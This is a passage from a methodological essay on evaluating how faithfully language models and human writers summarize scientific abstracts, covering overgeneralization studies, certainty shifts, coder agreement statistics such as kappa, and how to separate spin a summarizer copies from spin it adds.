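In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study measures "scope drift at the level of language" and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write. Readers expect a summary to include some interpretation, as discussion sections do, so almost any helpful rewording will count as an error when compared with such cautious text.

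Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of this. They agree that generic and present-tense claims can be justified and can make science easier to understand, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported any particular claim. They hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope that the original authors chose. They defend counting hedged claims on the same grounds, since the original authors may have avoided even a hedged generalization for lack of evidence.

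This standard for faithfulness is coherent, but it doesn't measure how much harm a departure does, and the breakdown by code suggests that most departures were less serious. Peters and Chin-Yee give this breakdown for the 800 summaries of the abstracts that the four older models wrote with the simple prompt. Of these, 148 made a generic claim where the abstract had none, and 117 changed the past tense to the present. Only 19 added a recommendation, while 30 removed one. Changes to recommendations are the most likely to affect a patient, and here the summaries were, if anything, more cautious than the abstracts.

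Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether wording affects how readers judge a scientific conclusion. They wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three versions each: a generic claim, a past-tense claim and a hedged claim. On five-point scales, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, rated how widely a conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate runs each.

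On average, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. So the codes track something readers notice, though the effect is not large. The past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, and laypeople still thought that past-tense claims applied broadly. This weakens the 2025 study's recommendation that developers make their models summarize results in the past tense, because the people most likely to overgeneralize might not notice the difference.

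The researchers also asked which wording best reports a significant result with a medium effect. Of the people who chose one, 64 percent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 percent preferred the same claim without "This study suggests that". The preferred wording is hedged, but it is in the present tense, so the 2025 codebook would count it as an overgeneralization if the source had used the past tense. This code is too strict to measure misleading summaries, because it penalizes the wording most people chose as the best report of the result.

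ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic claim in 26 of its 50 runs and DeepSeek in only 2. Both models rated generic claims as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, and Peters and colleagues suggest that this may be why models use them so often in summaries. But both models also rated past-tense claims higher than laypeople did, which suggests that they tend to rate scientific claims highly in general. The study had people and models judge single sentences without context, so it doesn't test what a model writes when it summarizes. It also didn't record whether the people or models already knew the findings.

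An evaluator can keep the three codes and remove most of these problems by changing how they are used:

- Match each claim in the summary with the claim it came from. The 2025 study classified whole texts, so one generic sentence anywhere in the source means that nothing in the summary can count as an overgeneralization. The phrase "an additional treatment option" in the breast cancer abstract could have this effect.
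- Report generic claims, tense and recommendations separately, and don't count a change of tense on its own.
- Record whether a hedge was present in the source, the summary or both.
- Add a code for lost limits, such as the dose, the patient group or the length of the study. "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control" is in the past tense but still omits them all.

### What newer models do

The ten models in the 2025 study date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them. No direct replication on models from late 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. Grawitch ran the three prompts on a single article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same generalizations, but calls this an anecdote. Two larger studies from 2026 are similar enough to be useful, although neither uses the same codes.

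*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a claim became more or less certain when a model rewrote it. The models rewrote single sentences that reported scientific findings, or sentences from radiology reports, and a language-model judge compared the certainty of each sentence before and after. The table shows the results for 397 scientific findings that models rewrote as newspaper copy. The last column is the total minus the share that became more certain.

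| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

For comparison, certainty changed in 23.9 percent of human-written news texts about the same findings, though their writers had more context and different aims. The Claude and Gemini models still made claims stronger more often than weaker, but GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many claims as it strengthened. The 2025 study's ranking of developers, with Claude closest to the source, doesn't hold for this task.

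In a further test, the models performed tasks that included summarizing on 500 whole abstracts. Between 15 and 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, depending on the model, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues have not yet checked this version of their judge properly against human ratings. If the result holds, condensing a text shifts claims towards greater certainty more than rewording a sentence does, perhaps because hedges are easy to cut. LLaMA 3.3 70B, which both studies tested, fits this pattern. It strengthened and weakened single scientific sentences about equally often, but strengthened claims from whole abstracts 3.6 times as often as it weakened them.

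The advice on settings and prompts doesn't carry over either. When Belem and colleagues set the temperature to 0, changes in certainty became more common in every model, and most of the additional changes made claims stronger. Prompting the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced the rate of changes in news rewriting from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. An evaluator can't assume that a low temperature or a request for accuracy helps or harms, and has to test the settings and prompts people will use.

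*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for accuracy had the opposite effect from the one in the 2025 study. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review, then tracked whether each original claim was kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. GPT-6 Astra weakened or limited 38 percent of the claims and retracted another 7.9 percent. The figures were 15 and 0.2 percent for GPT-4o, and 12 and 0.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra retracted claims just as often when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph and didn't mention reviewers. When the prompt asked only for polishing, almost all the retractions disappeared.

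Liao and colleagues studied revision rather than summarizing and used a program to track the claims, but they added a step that the other studies of claim strength lack. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged 58 of the claims, most of which GPT-6 Astra had apparently retracted. They agreed that 48 had changed. Both considered 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and they disagreed or were undecided about the rest. They judged every change warranted when both thought the claim was overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and unnecessary when both thought it was well supported.

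The same check would improve a study of summaries. Comparing two texts shows whether a claim became stronger or weaker, which may be enough for most claims. For a random sample of the changed claims, a coder can also judge whether the new wording fits the results better or worse than the old. For example, if a model changes "at least as effective" in the breast cancer abstract to "not shown to be better", the new claim is weaker but fits the results better.

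## Training coders and measuring their agreement

Two people who apply the same codebook to the same summary often reach different verdicts. Training reduces the differences but doesn't remove them, so a measured rate of distortion depends partly on who did the coding. Most spin researchers therefore have at least two people code each text, and some have published how often the coders agreed.

### Coding in pairs, step by step

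The usual procedure needs only small changes for summaries. The counts below come from the 34 studies of published articles that Chiu and colleagues reviewed.

1. Pilot the codebook on a few texts and rewrite the rules that cause confusion. Fewer than half of the research teams that wrote their own instrument had tested it in any way.
2. Train the coders on texts outside the sample. Galdino-Santos and colleagues had two coders independently assess five reviews that they didn't use later, and a more experienced researcher helped settle the differences. Balogun and colleagues calibrated their coders on "the first 10 abstracts" instead. If such abstracts stay in the sample, measured agreement will be too high, because the coders have already discussed them.
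3. Have two people code every text independently. Researchers in 27 of the 34 studies used several independent coders.
4. Hide where each text came from. Only two research teams concealed the author, funder or journal. Besides removing signs of which model wrote a summary, an evaluator can mix in summaries written by people.
5. Save both sets of codes before the coders talk to each other, and calculate agreement from these.
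6. Settle disputes by discussion, as 22 teams did, and give a third person the ones that remain. Ten teams used a third investigator.

Blinding probably matters more for summaries than for journal articles, because a coder who expects a certain model to exaggerate may read an ambiguous phrase as an exaggeration. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of overgeneralization, two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher coded 100 of them again without knowing the source of each summary. This is an easy way to check for bias, because the blinded researcher would have disagreed with the experts more often if knowing the source had swayed them.

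An evaluator who can't have every summary coded twice can have a random subset coded twice instead. That measures agreement between coders, but it leaves the first coder's mistakes in the rest of the sample.

Practice texts should cover every code, even the rare ones. The raters in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* sometimes confused "negative" results, which favoured the comparison treatment, with nonsignificant ones. The researchers recommend including at least one trial with a negative result in the practice set. They also suggest listing whether a higher score is better on each outcome measure, because raters sometimes got this wrong.

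### From raw agreement to kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which two coders gave the same verdict. It is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. If two coders each mark 5 percent of summaries as unfaithful at random, they will still agree on about 90 percent of them.

Kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. Then

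$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of texts that each coder marks as spin. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that it could have been. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse.

In the 2010 study of nonsignificant trials, Boutron and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.47 for spin in abstract conclusions, 58 percent of which contained it. Assuming that each coder marked about that share, chance agreement was $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 = 0.513$. Solving the formula for raw agreement gives

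$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1-p_e) = 0.513 + 0.47 \times 0.487 = 0.742.$$

So the coders agreed on about 74 percent of the 72 abstracts and disagreed on roughly 19. If only 5 percent of the conclusions had contained spin, chance agreement would have been 90.5 percent, and the same kappa would have meant raw agreement of 95 percent. The table shows possible counts for both cases with 200 texts.

| | Spin in 58% of texts | Spin in 5% of texts |
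|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark spin | 90 | 5 |
| Only the first does | 26 | 5 |
| Only the second does | 26 | 5 |
| Neither does | 58 | 185 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Chance that one coder confirms the other's mark | 78% | 50% |

The last row gives information that neither raw agreement nor kappa provides. When spin is rare, coders agree on nearly all texts, but half of the texts that one coder marks would not be marked by the other. The marked texts are the ones that matter to an evaluator who wants to count distorted summaries.

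Kappa also depends on how common spin is, so it can change even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. If two coders each correctly classify 90 percent of texts with spin and 90 percent of texts without it, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82 percent of texts however common spin is. But kappa will be 0.64 if half the texts contain spin and only 0.25 if 5 percent do. A drop in kappa between a set of nonsignificant trials and a set of significant ones is therefore weak evidence that the coding got worse.

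Many kappas are also imprecise. An approximate standard error for $n$ texts is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}.$$

For the 72 abstract conclusions this is about 0.11, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.68.

### Agreement in published studies

| What the coders judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Spin in reports of nonsignificant trials (Boutron and colleagues) | 0.47 for abstract conclusions; a second value of 0.64 |
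| Spin in press releases about trials and in the related articles | mean 0.56, range 0.43 to 0.69 |
| Spin in titles and abstracts of nonsignificant trials (Hamdan and colleagues) | 0.67 |
| Generic claims, present tense and recommendations (Peters and Chin-Yee) | 0.79 to 0.95 |

Chance could explain the differences between the first three rows. Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 53 percent of 66 reports, so their kappa corresponds to about 84 percent raw agreement. The interval for their kappa runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.85 and overlaps widely with the interval for the 2010 study.

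The adjectives researchers attach to these numbers are no help, because different studies use different adjectives for the same value. Hamdan and colleagues call 0.67 "substantial", and Balogun and colleagues would too. The same value is "high" on the scale in *Three in every four systematic reviews and meta‐analyses*, which covers reviews of knee ligament surgery, and "moderate" on the scale in the robotics study.

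Some published kappas don't measure agreement on spin. Galdino-Santos and colleagues report kappas of 0.86 for selecting studies and 0.81 and 0.89 for two checklists of review quality, but none for spin, their main outcome. Balogun and colleagues describe using kappa for screening articles, as do the knee surgery researchers. Deciding whether an article is a systematic review about knees is much easier than deciding whether its conclusion is spun, so a high kappa for screening is no evidence that the spin codes are reliable.

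### Why some codes are more reliable

The codebooks may explain the gap between the last row of the table and the others. A coder can find a present-tense claim by reading only the sentence, but finding spin in a conclusion requires deciding which outcome was primary, whether its result was significant, what the conclusion claims, and whether that claim goes too far. As a rough illustration, if two coders agree on each decision 93 percent of the time, and any disagreement changes the verdict, they will agree on the verdict only about 75 percent of the time.

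Comparing different studies can't settle this, because the coders and texts differ too. The robotics study is better evidence, because two raters independently applied all seven items to the same 160 abstracts.

| Item | Abstracts with spin, after consensus | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events not mentioned | 90% | 95.6% | 0.78 |
| Focus on significant results other than the primary one | 30% | 83.1% | 0.60 |
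| Nonsignificant primary results not reported | 53% | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Primary outcome omitted | 49% | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Nonsignificant primary result presented as effective | 77% | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| Treatment recommended without a clinically important effect | 23% | 73.8% | 0.28 |
| Negative primary results omitted | 1% | 92.5% | 0.10 |

The most reliable item is about whether the abstract mentions something, while the two items about overenthusiasm and unjustified recommendations are among the least reliable. The item with the lowest kappa scored so low largely because the practice was rare. Its figures work out to 12 abstracts marked by only one rater and one marked by both.

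Surface features partly explain agreement. Kappa was only 0.48 for whether an abstract omitted the primary outcome, which seems easy to check. The raters first had to identify that outcome, and 28 percent of the trials didn't name one. Some had more than 20 outcomes. The researchers suggest using the first outcome in the methods section in such cases. A better solution for a test of summaries is to look up the primary outcome once, before coding starts, and give it to both coders, so that they can disagree only about the summary.

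The researchers reached only these values even after rewriting the definitions and holding five calibration exercises on varied trials. They now recommend splitting the item on overenthusiastic interpretation into parts, such as "relies on change within one group" and "uses words that imply significance".

They also want strict rules, with examples, for what counts as a recommendation. The phrase "is a treatment option", for instance, caused trouble. The breast cancer abstract contains almost the same phrase, and two trained coders could easily disagree about whether it is a recommendation.

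### Reliable codes that measure the wrong thing

A code can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what the evaluator cares about. If coders were told to call every summary of more than 60 words misleading, kappa would be 1, but the results would be useless.

Real codebooks contain milder versions of this. Peters and Chin-Yee's grammatical codes are easy to agree on, but they count a harmless change of tense the same as a claim that a drug is safe. Under the robotics item on adverse events, an unmentioned skin irritation is scored the same as a concealed serious fall. Galdino-Santos and colleagues' fixed threshold for "wide" confidence intervals is another example.

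So achieving some of that reliability probably did reduce validity. But arbitrary rules don't always make coding reliable. The robotics raters needed to know the smallest effect that would matter to patients. None of their five practice trials reported it, and searching the literature took too long, so they set it at 15 percent of the scale. Kappa for the item that used this rule was still only 0.28, partly because the raters disagreed about whether vague phrases counted as recommendations.

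It makes sense to keep both kinds of code for summaries. Coders can record simple facts, such as whether the summary reports the primary result and whether a secondary result comes before it, and then judge separately whether the summary as a whole would mislead. The evaluator can rely on the simple facts if they predict the overall judgement well, but a high kappa alone doesn't show that they identify misleading summaries.

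### Annotation in datasets of faithful summaries

Researchers who build datasets of model summaries have the same problem, and some of them put more work into training than most spin researchers do. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Both annotators were graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI. They studied standard examples and had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. The annotation software accepted only labels consistent with the annotator's answers to intermediate questions, such as whether the document supports the sentence. Five language models then checked the labels, and the annotators reviewed any that a model flagged as a possible mistake.

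A second annotator reviewed the labels the first had assigned. People who see an existing label tend to accept it, so agreement at this stage would overstate how often two independent annotators agree. The main text gives no kappa or similar measure. Ding and colleagues also thank an outside reader for correcting dozens of errors that remained in the dataset despite a careful process.

*PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian dataset, used three annotators per item. It started with 4,000 summarization items that were supposed to contain an invented claim and kept the 3,917 in which at least two annotators found one. It reports agreement of 0.91 on Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to how common each verdict is. For two coders and two verdicts, AC1 replaces kappa's chance term with $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of texts the coders mark.

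The AC1 of 0.91 in *PerHalluEval* can't be compared with the kappas for spin. For the 200 texts in which 5 percent contained spin, kappa was 0.47, but AC1 is 0.94. Two annotators who ignored the texts and each marked a random 95 percent of them would get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. Nearly all items in *PerHalluEval* ended up with the same verdict, so its 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two measures by publishing four counts: the texts marked by both coders, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Readers can then calculate either measure. Evaluators should at least report raw agreement beside kappa, as does *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension*, a review whose screeners rejected most articles.

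Annotators can also agree with one another without following the definition. The usual definition is that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single label. It used five language models to score each sentence, then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score and with its average. The human labels matched the average better for all five models in two of the four datasets, and for three of the five models in the other two.

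A manual review then covered 78 sentences from summaries that annotators had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a problem. It found 61 of the sentences unfaithful. The annotators had apparently accepted summaries that were mostly right. Two annotators who are lenient in the same way will make the same errors and still have a high kappa.

For unsupported claims, coders can label each sentence and use a fixed rule to turn the labels into a verdict on the summary. This doesn't work for misleading selection, because every sentence may be true. Coders should therefore label the sentences first and then judge the summary as a whole, without averaging the two results.

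### What consensus hides

A rate published after coders settle their disputes doesn't show that they disagreed. In the robotics study, 77 percent of abstracts presented a nonsignificant primary result as evidence of effectiveness. The agreement figures imply that both raters originally marked about 90 of the 160 abstracts, or 56 percent, and that only one rater marked another 44. Depending on how the raters settled those 44, the rate could have been anywhere from 56 to 84 percent. They apparently resolved about three quarters of the disputes in favour of spin, but other raters using the same codebook might have resolved them differently.

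The same calculation for the 2010 study gives a range of roughly 45 to 71 percent around the published 58 percent. That is about as wide as the published interval of 46 to 70 percent, which accounts for the sampling error from having 72 trials but not for uncertainty in the coding.

This can decide a comparison between models. Suppose coders read 100 summaries from each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
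|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark distortion | 30 | 24 |
| Only one coder does | 4 | 16 |
| Possible rates after consensus | 30–34% | 24–40% |

Either model could come out ahead, depending on how the disputes over model B are resolved, so the evaluator should report that the comparison is unsettled. The evaluator could also look into why model B produces so many borderline summaries. Perhaps it hedges in a way that one coder reads as real uncertainty and the other as filler.

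Whether a disagreement between coders belongs in the results depends on its cause. If a coder overlooked a number, the corrected verdict should replace the mistaken one. If the codebook doesn't cover the case, the evaluator should add a rule and recode the earlier texts that it affects. But if both coders have read the text carefully and can defend their verdicts under the rules, the results should include the disagreement, because it is information about the text that a forced consensus would discard.

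Ding and colleagues used a separate category for claims that are correct only with outside knowledge. One of their summaries said a golfer had won the Masters Tournament six times, while the article said only that he had collected six green jackets. A reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket would call the sentence supported, and one who doesn't would not. About 9 percent of sentences fell into this category, while fewer than 1 percent were ambiguous because of their wording. Most of the unclear cases in these summaries therefore depended on whether coders could use background knowledge, and an evaluator can set a rule for that in advance.

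Unanimous verdicts can hide ambiguity too. Ding and colleagues reviewed labels from FaithBench, the earlier collection of model summaries. One article reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to "Syrian airspace". All the FaithBench annotators labelled the change an error, but Ding and colleagues argue that the verdict depends on what "its" refers to. Agreement statistics can't reveal a case like this because the annotators didn't disagree. Coders would catch some of these cases if they were asked to mark any text that a reasonable person might read differently, even when they are sure of their own verdict.

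## Separating distortion a model copies from distortion it adds

Suppose coders agree that 40 of 100 model summaries contain spin. A developer can't tell from that number what to fix, because the model may have copied the spin from the source abstracts or added it by exaggerating. If it copied the spin, another model might well do the same. To tell the two cases apart, coders have to apply one codebook to both the source and the summary, and the evaluator has to compare the results for each pair.

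### From abstract to press release to news story

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) made this comparison for press releases. They searched EurekAlert!, an online database of science press releases, for a four-month period and screened 498 results. They kept the 70 press releases about two-arm randomized trials, then coded each release and the conclusion of the matching abstract. They used the 2010 codebook, adapted to also cover trials with significant results.

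They found spin in 28 of the 70 abstract conclusions (40 percent) and 33 of the 70 press releases (47 percent). Press releases contained spin only slightly more often overall, but they were much more likely to contain it when the abstract did (26 of 28, or 93 percent) than when it didn't (7 of 42, or 17 percent).

Spin was also more common in press releases about trials with fewer than 112 patients (63 percent, against 31 percent for larger trials) and about trials in specialized journals (58 percent, against 34 percent for general ones). But when the researchers analysed these factors together, only spin in the abstract still predicted spin in the press release. The risk ratio, which is the share of press releases with spin when the abstract had spin divided by the share when it did not, was 5.6 (interval 2.8 to 11.0). Spin was about equally common in releases written by press officers (48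 percent) and by other writers (47 percent).

Spin was also about as common in press releases for the 24 trials with only nonsignificant primary outcomes (46 percent) as in those for the rest (48 percent). In the myeloma trials, by contrast, spin was three times as common in nonsignificant trials. The adapted codebook may partly explain the discrepancy, since it counts unjustified safety claims and extrapolation as spin, and both can occur in any trial. The margin of error on the two-point difference is also about 25 points, so the study can't rule out a sizeable gap.

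Yavchitz and colleagues found news coverage for 41 of the trials and, for each one, coded the story that devoted the most words to the trial. In this group, 16 of the 17 spun abstracts led to a press release with the same spin, and 3 of the 24 abstracts without spin led to a spun press release. The news stories repeated the spin in all 19 cases, and only two other stories contained any, so journalists added very little of their own.

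The researchers also tested whether the press releases changed what a reader would conclude. Different pairs of assessors read the articles, the press releases and the news stories, so nobody judging a press release knew what the article contained. Each pair used a five-point scale, from "definitely" to "definitely not", to rate whether patients should get the treatment. The researchers then grouped these ratings into three categories.

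| Verdict on the treatment | From the full article | From the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 38 (54%) | 55 (79%) |
| Neutral | 18 (26%) | 2 (3%) |
| Not beneficial | 14 (20%) | 13 (19%) |

Almost no neutral verdicts remained when assessors judged the trials from press releases instead of full articles. The press releases led them to overestimate the treatment in 19 of the 70 trials (27 percent) and underestimate it in 3. But assessors had already rated the treatment "beneficial", the highest rating, in 38 trials after reading the full article, so they could overestimate it only in the other 32. They did so in 59 percent of those.

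Assessors overestimated the treatment's benefit from 16 of the 33 press releases with spin and 3 of the 37 without. Different people read the articles and the press releases, so a more generous pair of press-release readers could account for part of the overall shift, but it would not so easily explain the gap between press releases with and without spin. About half of the press releases with spin did not lead to an overestimate, so finding spin in a text does not prove that the text misleads readers.

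### Retention and introduction rates

The 41 trials with news coverage fit into a two-by-two table:

| | Press release with spin | Press release without spin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract with spin | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Abstract without spin | 3 | 21 | 24 |

Each row gives one rate. The retention rate is the share of distorted sources whose summaries keep the distortion. The introduction rate is the share of undistorted sources whose summaries contain distortion.

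$$\text{retention} = \frac{16}{17} = 94\%, \qquad \text{introduction} = \frac{3}{24} = 12.5\%.$$

Both estimates are rough because there are so few trials. The 95 percent intervals run from 71 to nearly 100 percent for retention and from 3 to 32 percent for introduction. The full sample of 70 gives similar rates, 93 and 17 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk ratio of 5.6, but this ratio is a poor substitute for the two rates. A writer who kept 28 percent of the spin and added spin to 5 percent of clean abstracts would be far better but have the same ratio.

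The two rates also explain why the overall share of spun summaries depends on the test set. If a share $p$ of the sources is distorted, and the retention and introduction rates are $r$ and $i$, the share of distorted summaries is

$$q = pr + (1-p)i.$$

With $r = 0.93$ and $i = 0.17$, a set in which 40 percent of abstracts contain spin leads to spin in 47 percent of summaries. If 97 percent of the abstracts contain spin, as in the trials of robotic physiotherapy, 91 percent of the summaries do. The same summarizer seems to add spin in the first case and remove it in the second. The two percentages are equal when the share of abstracts with spin is $p = i/(1 - r + i)$, which here is about 70 percent. Reporting only that spin fell from 97 to 91 percent would make the summarizer look good even though it keeps nearly all the spin it receives.

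Several things can put a pair in the wrong cell of the table:

- **The summary has different spin from the source.** A summary might drop the claim of equivalence and add an unjustified recommendation. A yes-or-no code would count this as retention, so coders need to record the kind of spin. In the 2012 study, 6 abstract conclusions and 11 press releases stressed improvement within one group. At least five press releases must therefore have added this kind of spin, whether or not their abstracts contained another.
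- **The spin came from a part of the source that nobody coded.** Yavchitz and colleagues coded only the abstract's conclusion, and they note that they can't tell whether the spin in a press release came from elsewhere in the article. Some of their 7 apparent introductions could be copies. For a model, coders should read everything it received.
- **The coders missed spin in the source.** Suppose 50 of 100 abstracts contain spin, and a model copies all of it and adds none. If coders miss the spin in 5 abstracts but notice it in the summaries, 5 of the 55 supposedly clean abstracts have spun summaries, and the introduction rate is 9 percent instead of zero.

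The last two errors take little effort to correct. Whenever a model appears to have added a distortion, someone can check whether the source already contains it.

Many evaluations of summaries can't be used to fill in the table because they code the wrong pair of texts, or too little of them. For *Trial Files*, a project that summarizes practice-changing trials for clinicians, an annotator compared 30 summaries with the published abstracts on seven points, such as sample size, comparator and primary outcome, but not on the authors' conclusion. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often news summaries by 27 systems present an event through an interpretive lens. Several large models did so more often than the human-written summaries of the same BBC articles. For an article about donkey and water buffalo meat in South African burgers and sausages, the human summary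 attributed the finding to a study, while a system's summary described "a growing scandal".

Comparing a model's summary with a human's shows what a person would have written, but it can't show whether a word like "scandal" came from the article. An evaluator who coded the article as well as both summaries could measure how often the model retains the article's distortion and how often it introduces its own, then compare both rates with a person's.

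Even complete tables leave some doubt about cause. If a small trial has a disappointing result, its authors and its press officer may each spin it independently, and the press officer's spin would then count as retained. Researchers have rewritten some spun abstracts without spin, and these pairs can help resolve the doubt. If a model summarizes both versions of an abstract, the trial is the same and only the wording differs, so any consistent difference between the summaries comes from the wording.

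Another option is to leave the authors' interpretation out of the input. *Faithful by Design* does roughly this with 1,800 summaries. Its three models received fields from each trial's registry record, including the outcome results, but no published abstract, so they had no journal conclusion to copy. A single annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The mean was 2.71 for selective reporting but only 1.55 for unsupported claims, which suggests that these models could go beyond the data even without an abstract to copy from. Scores from one annotator are weak evidence, though, and this kind of test can't measure how much spin a model copies in ordinary use.

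### Net counts hide changes in both directions

The overgeneralization study by Peters and Chin-Yee contains the counts for a full table, although its main comparison uses net figures. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion. The other 92 were the only ones to which a model could add one. These are the results for the four older models with the simple prompt:

| Model | Added | Removed | Net change | Introduction rate (of 92) | Retention rate (of 108) |
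|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 10 | 13 | −3 | 10.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 9 | +14 | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43 | 17 | +26 | 46.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 | 8 | +33 | 44.6% | 92.6% |

Claude 2's summaries were slightly more restrained than the abstracts by the net figure. (The published table gives its net change as 0, but the counts of 105 generalized summaries and 108 generalized abstracts give −3.) However, 23 summaries differed from their abstracts. Ten added a generalization and 13 removed one, and the removals don't help someone who reads one of the 10. Net figures can also reverse a ranking. Although LLaMA 2 added more generalizations than GPT-4 Turbo and removed twice as many, its net change is smaller.

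The choice of denominator matters just as much. Peters and Chin-Yee divide additions by all 200 abstracts, which gives 5 percent for Claude 2 and 20.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Dividing by the 92 abstracts at risk gives 10.9 and 44.6 percent. A user would want the second rate, which estimates how likely a summary is to be careless when its source is careful.

Dividing by the number of abstracts at risk also makes different test sets easier to compare. The study tested the newer models only on the 100 medical abstracts, 80 of which were restricted and therefore at risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added generalizations to 14 percent of all its summaries, almost three times Claude 2's 5 percent. As shares of the abstracts at risk, the rates are 17.5 and 10.9 percent, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Other models had high rates that rise further with this denominator. LLaMA 3.3 added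 a generalization to 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts, which raises its rate from 71 to 89 percent.

Coding errors inflate the gross counts, which is a reason to report net counts too. The kappas in this study, 0.79 to 0.95, imply that two coders would disagree on roughly 2.5 to 10 percent of texts when about half are generalized. If every summary matched its abstract, coding both texts would still produce between 5 and 21 apparent changes in 200 pairs. Claude 2's 23 changes barely exceed that range. Random errors create both apparent additions and apparent removals, which mostly cancel in the net count, but GPT-4 Turbo's 41 additions and 8 removals are too many and too lopsided to be noise.

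Sentiment gives a second example. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had models summarize 1,000 news interviews and used another model to label each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.6 percent of the summaries went from neutral to negative and 11.2 percent from negative to neutral. The share of negative texts fell by less than 3 points, although about a quarter of the labels changed. On product reviews, the changes mostly went one way, with 7.4 percent going from positive to neutral and only 2.6 percent from neutral to positive. Net changes in the share of each label would therefore show the shift in the reviews but miss most of the changes in the interviews, which largely cancelled out.

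### Errors per sentence and errors per summary

Faithfulness studies often report the share of sentences with an error, while spin studies report the share of documents with spin. The first number is nearly always much smaller, regardless of which kind of text is better.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report one of the most quoted rates of unsupported sentences in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors found that 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47 percent, contained something the transcript didn't support. They judged 84 of these serious enough to affect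 diagnosis or treatment.

If each sentence has the same probability $s$ of an error, and errors are independent, the probability that a summary of $k$ sentences contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

For $s = 0.0147$ and $k = 20$, this is 26 percent. At the notes' average length of 29 sentences, it would be 35 percent. So "wrong in about one sentence in 70" and "wrong in about one note in three" could both be accurate descriptions of the same model.

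These errors probably violate the independence assumption. Of the 191 errors, 54 came from the 25 notes in one experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts. Another experiment produced 9. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) shows how much clustering can lower the share of responses that contain errors. It tested three tools on questions about a set of documents and found errors in 12 of 40 responses, or 30 percent. The faulty responses typically contained several errors each, and the averages imply about 31 errors in all. If those errors had been scattered independently over the 40 responses, they would have affected about 54 percent of them.

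Because errors cluster, the formula usually overstates the share of faulty summaries. The 191 errors can affect at most 191 of the 450 notes, or 42 percent. The true share could be far lower, and finding it would require counting the notes that contain errors.

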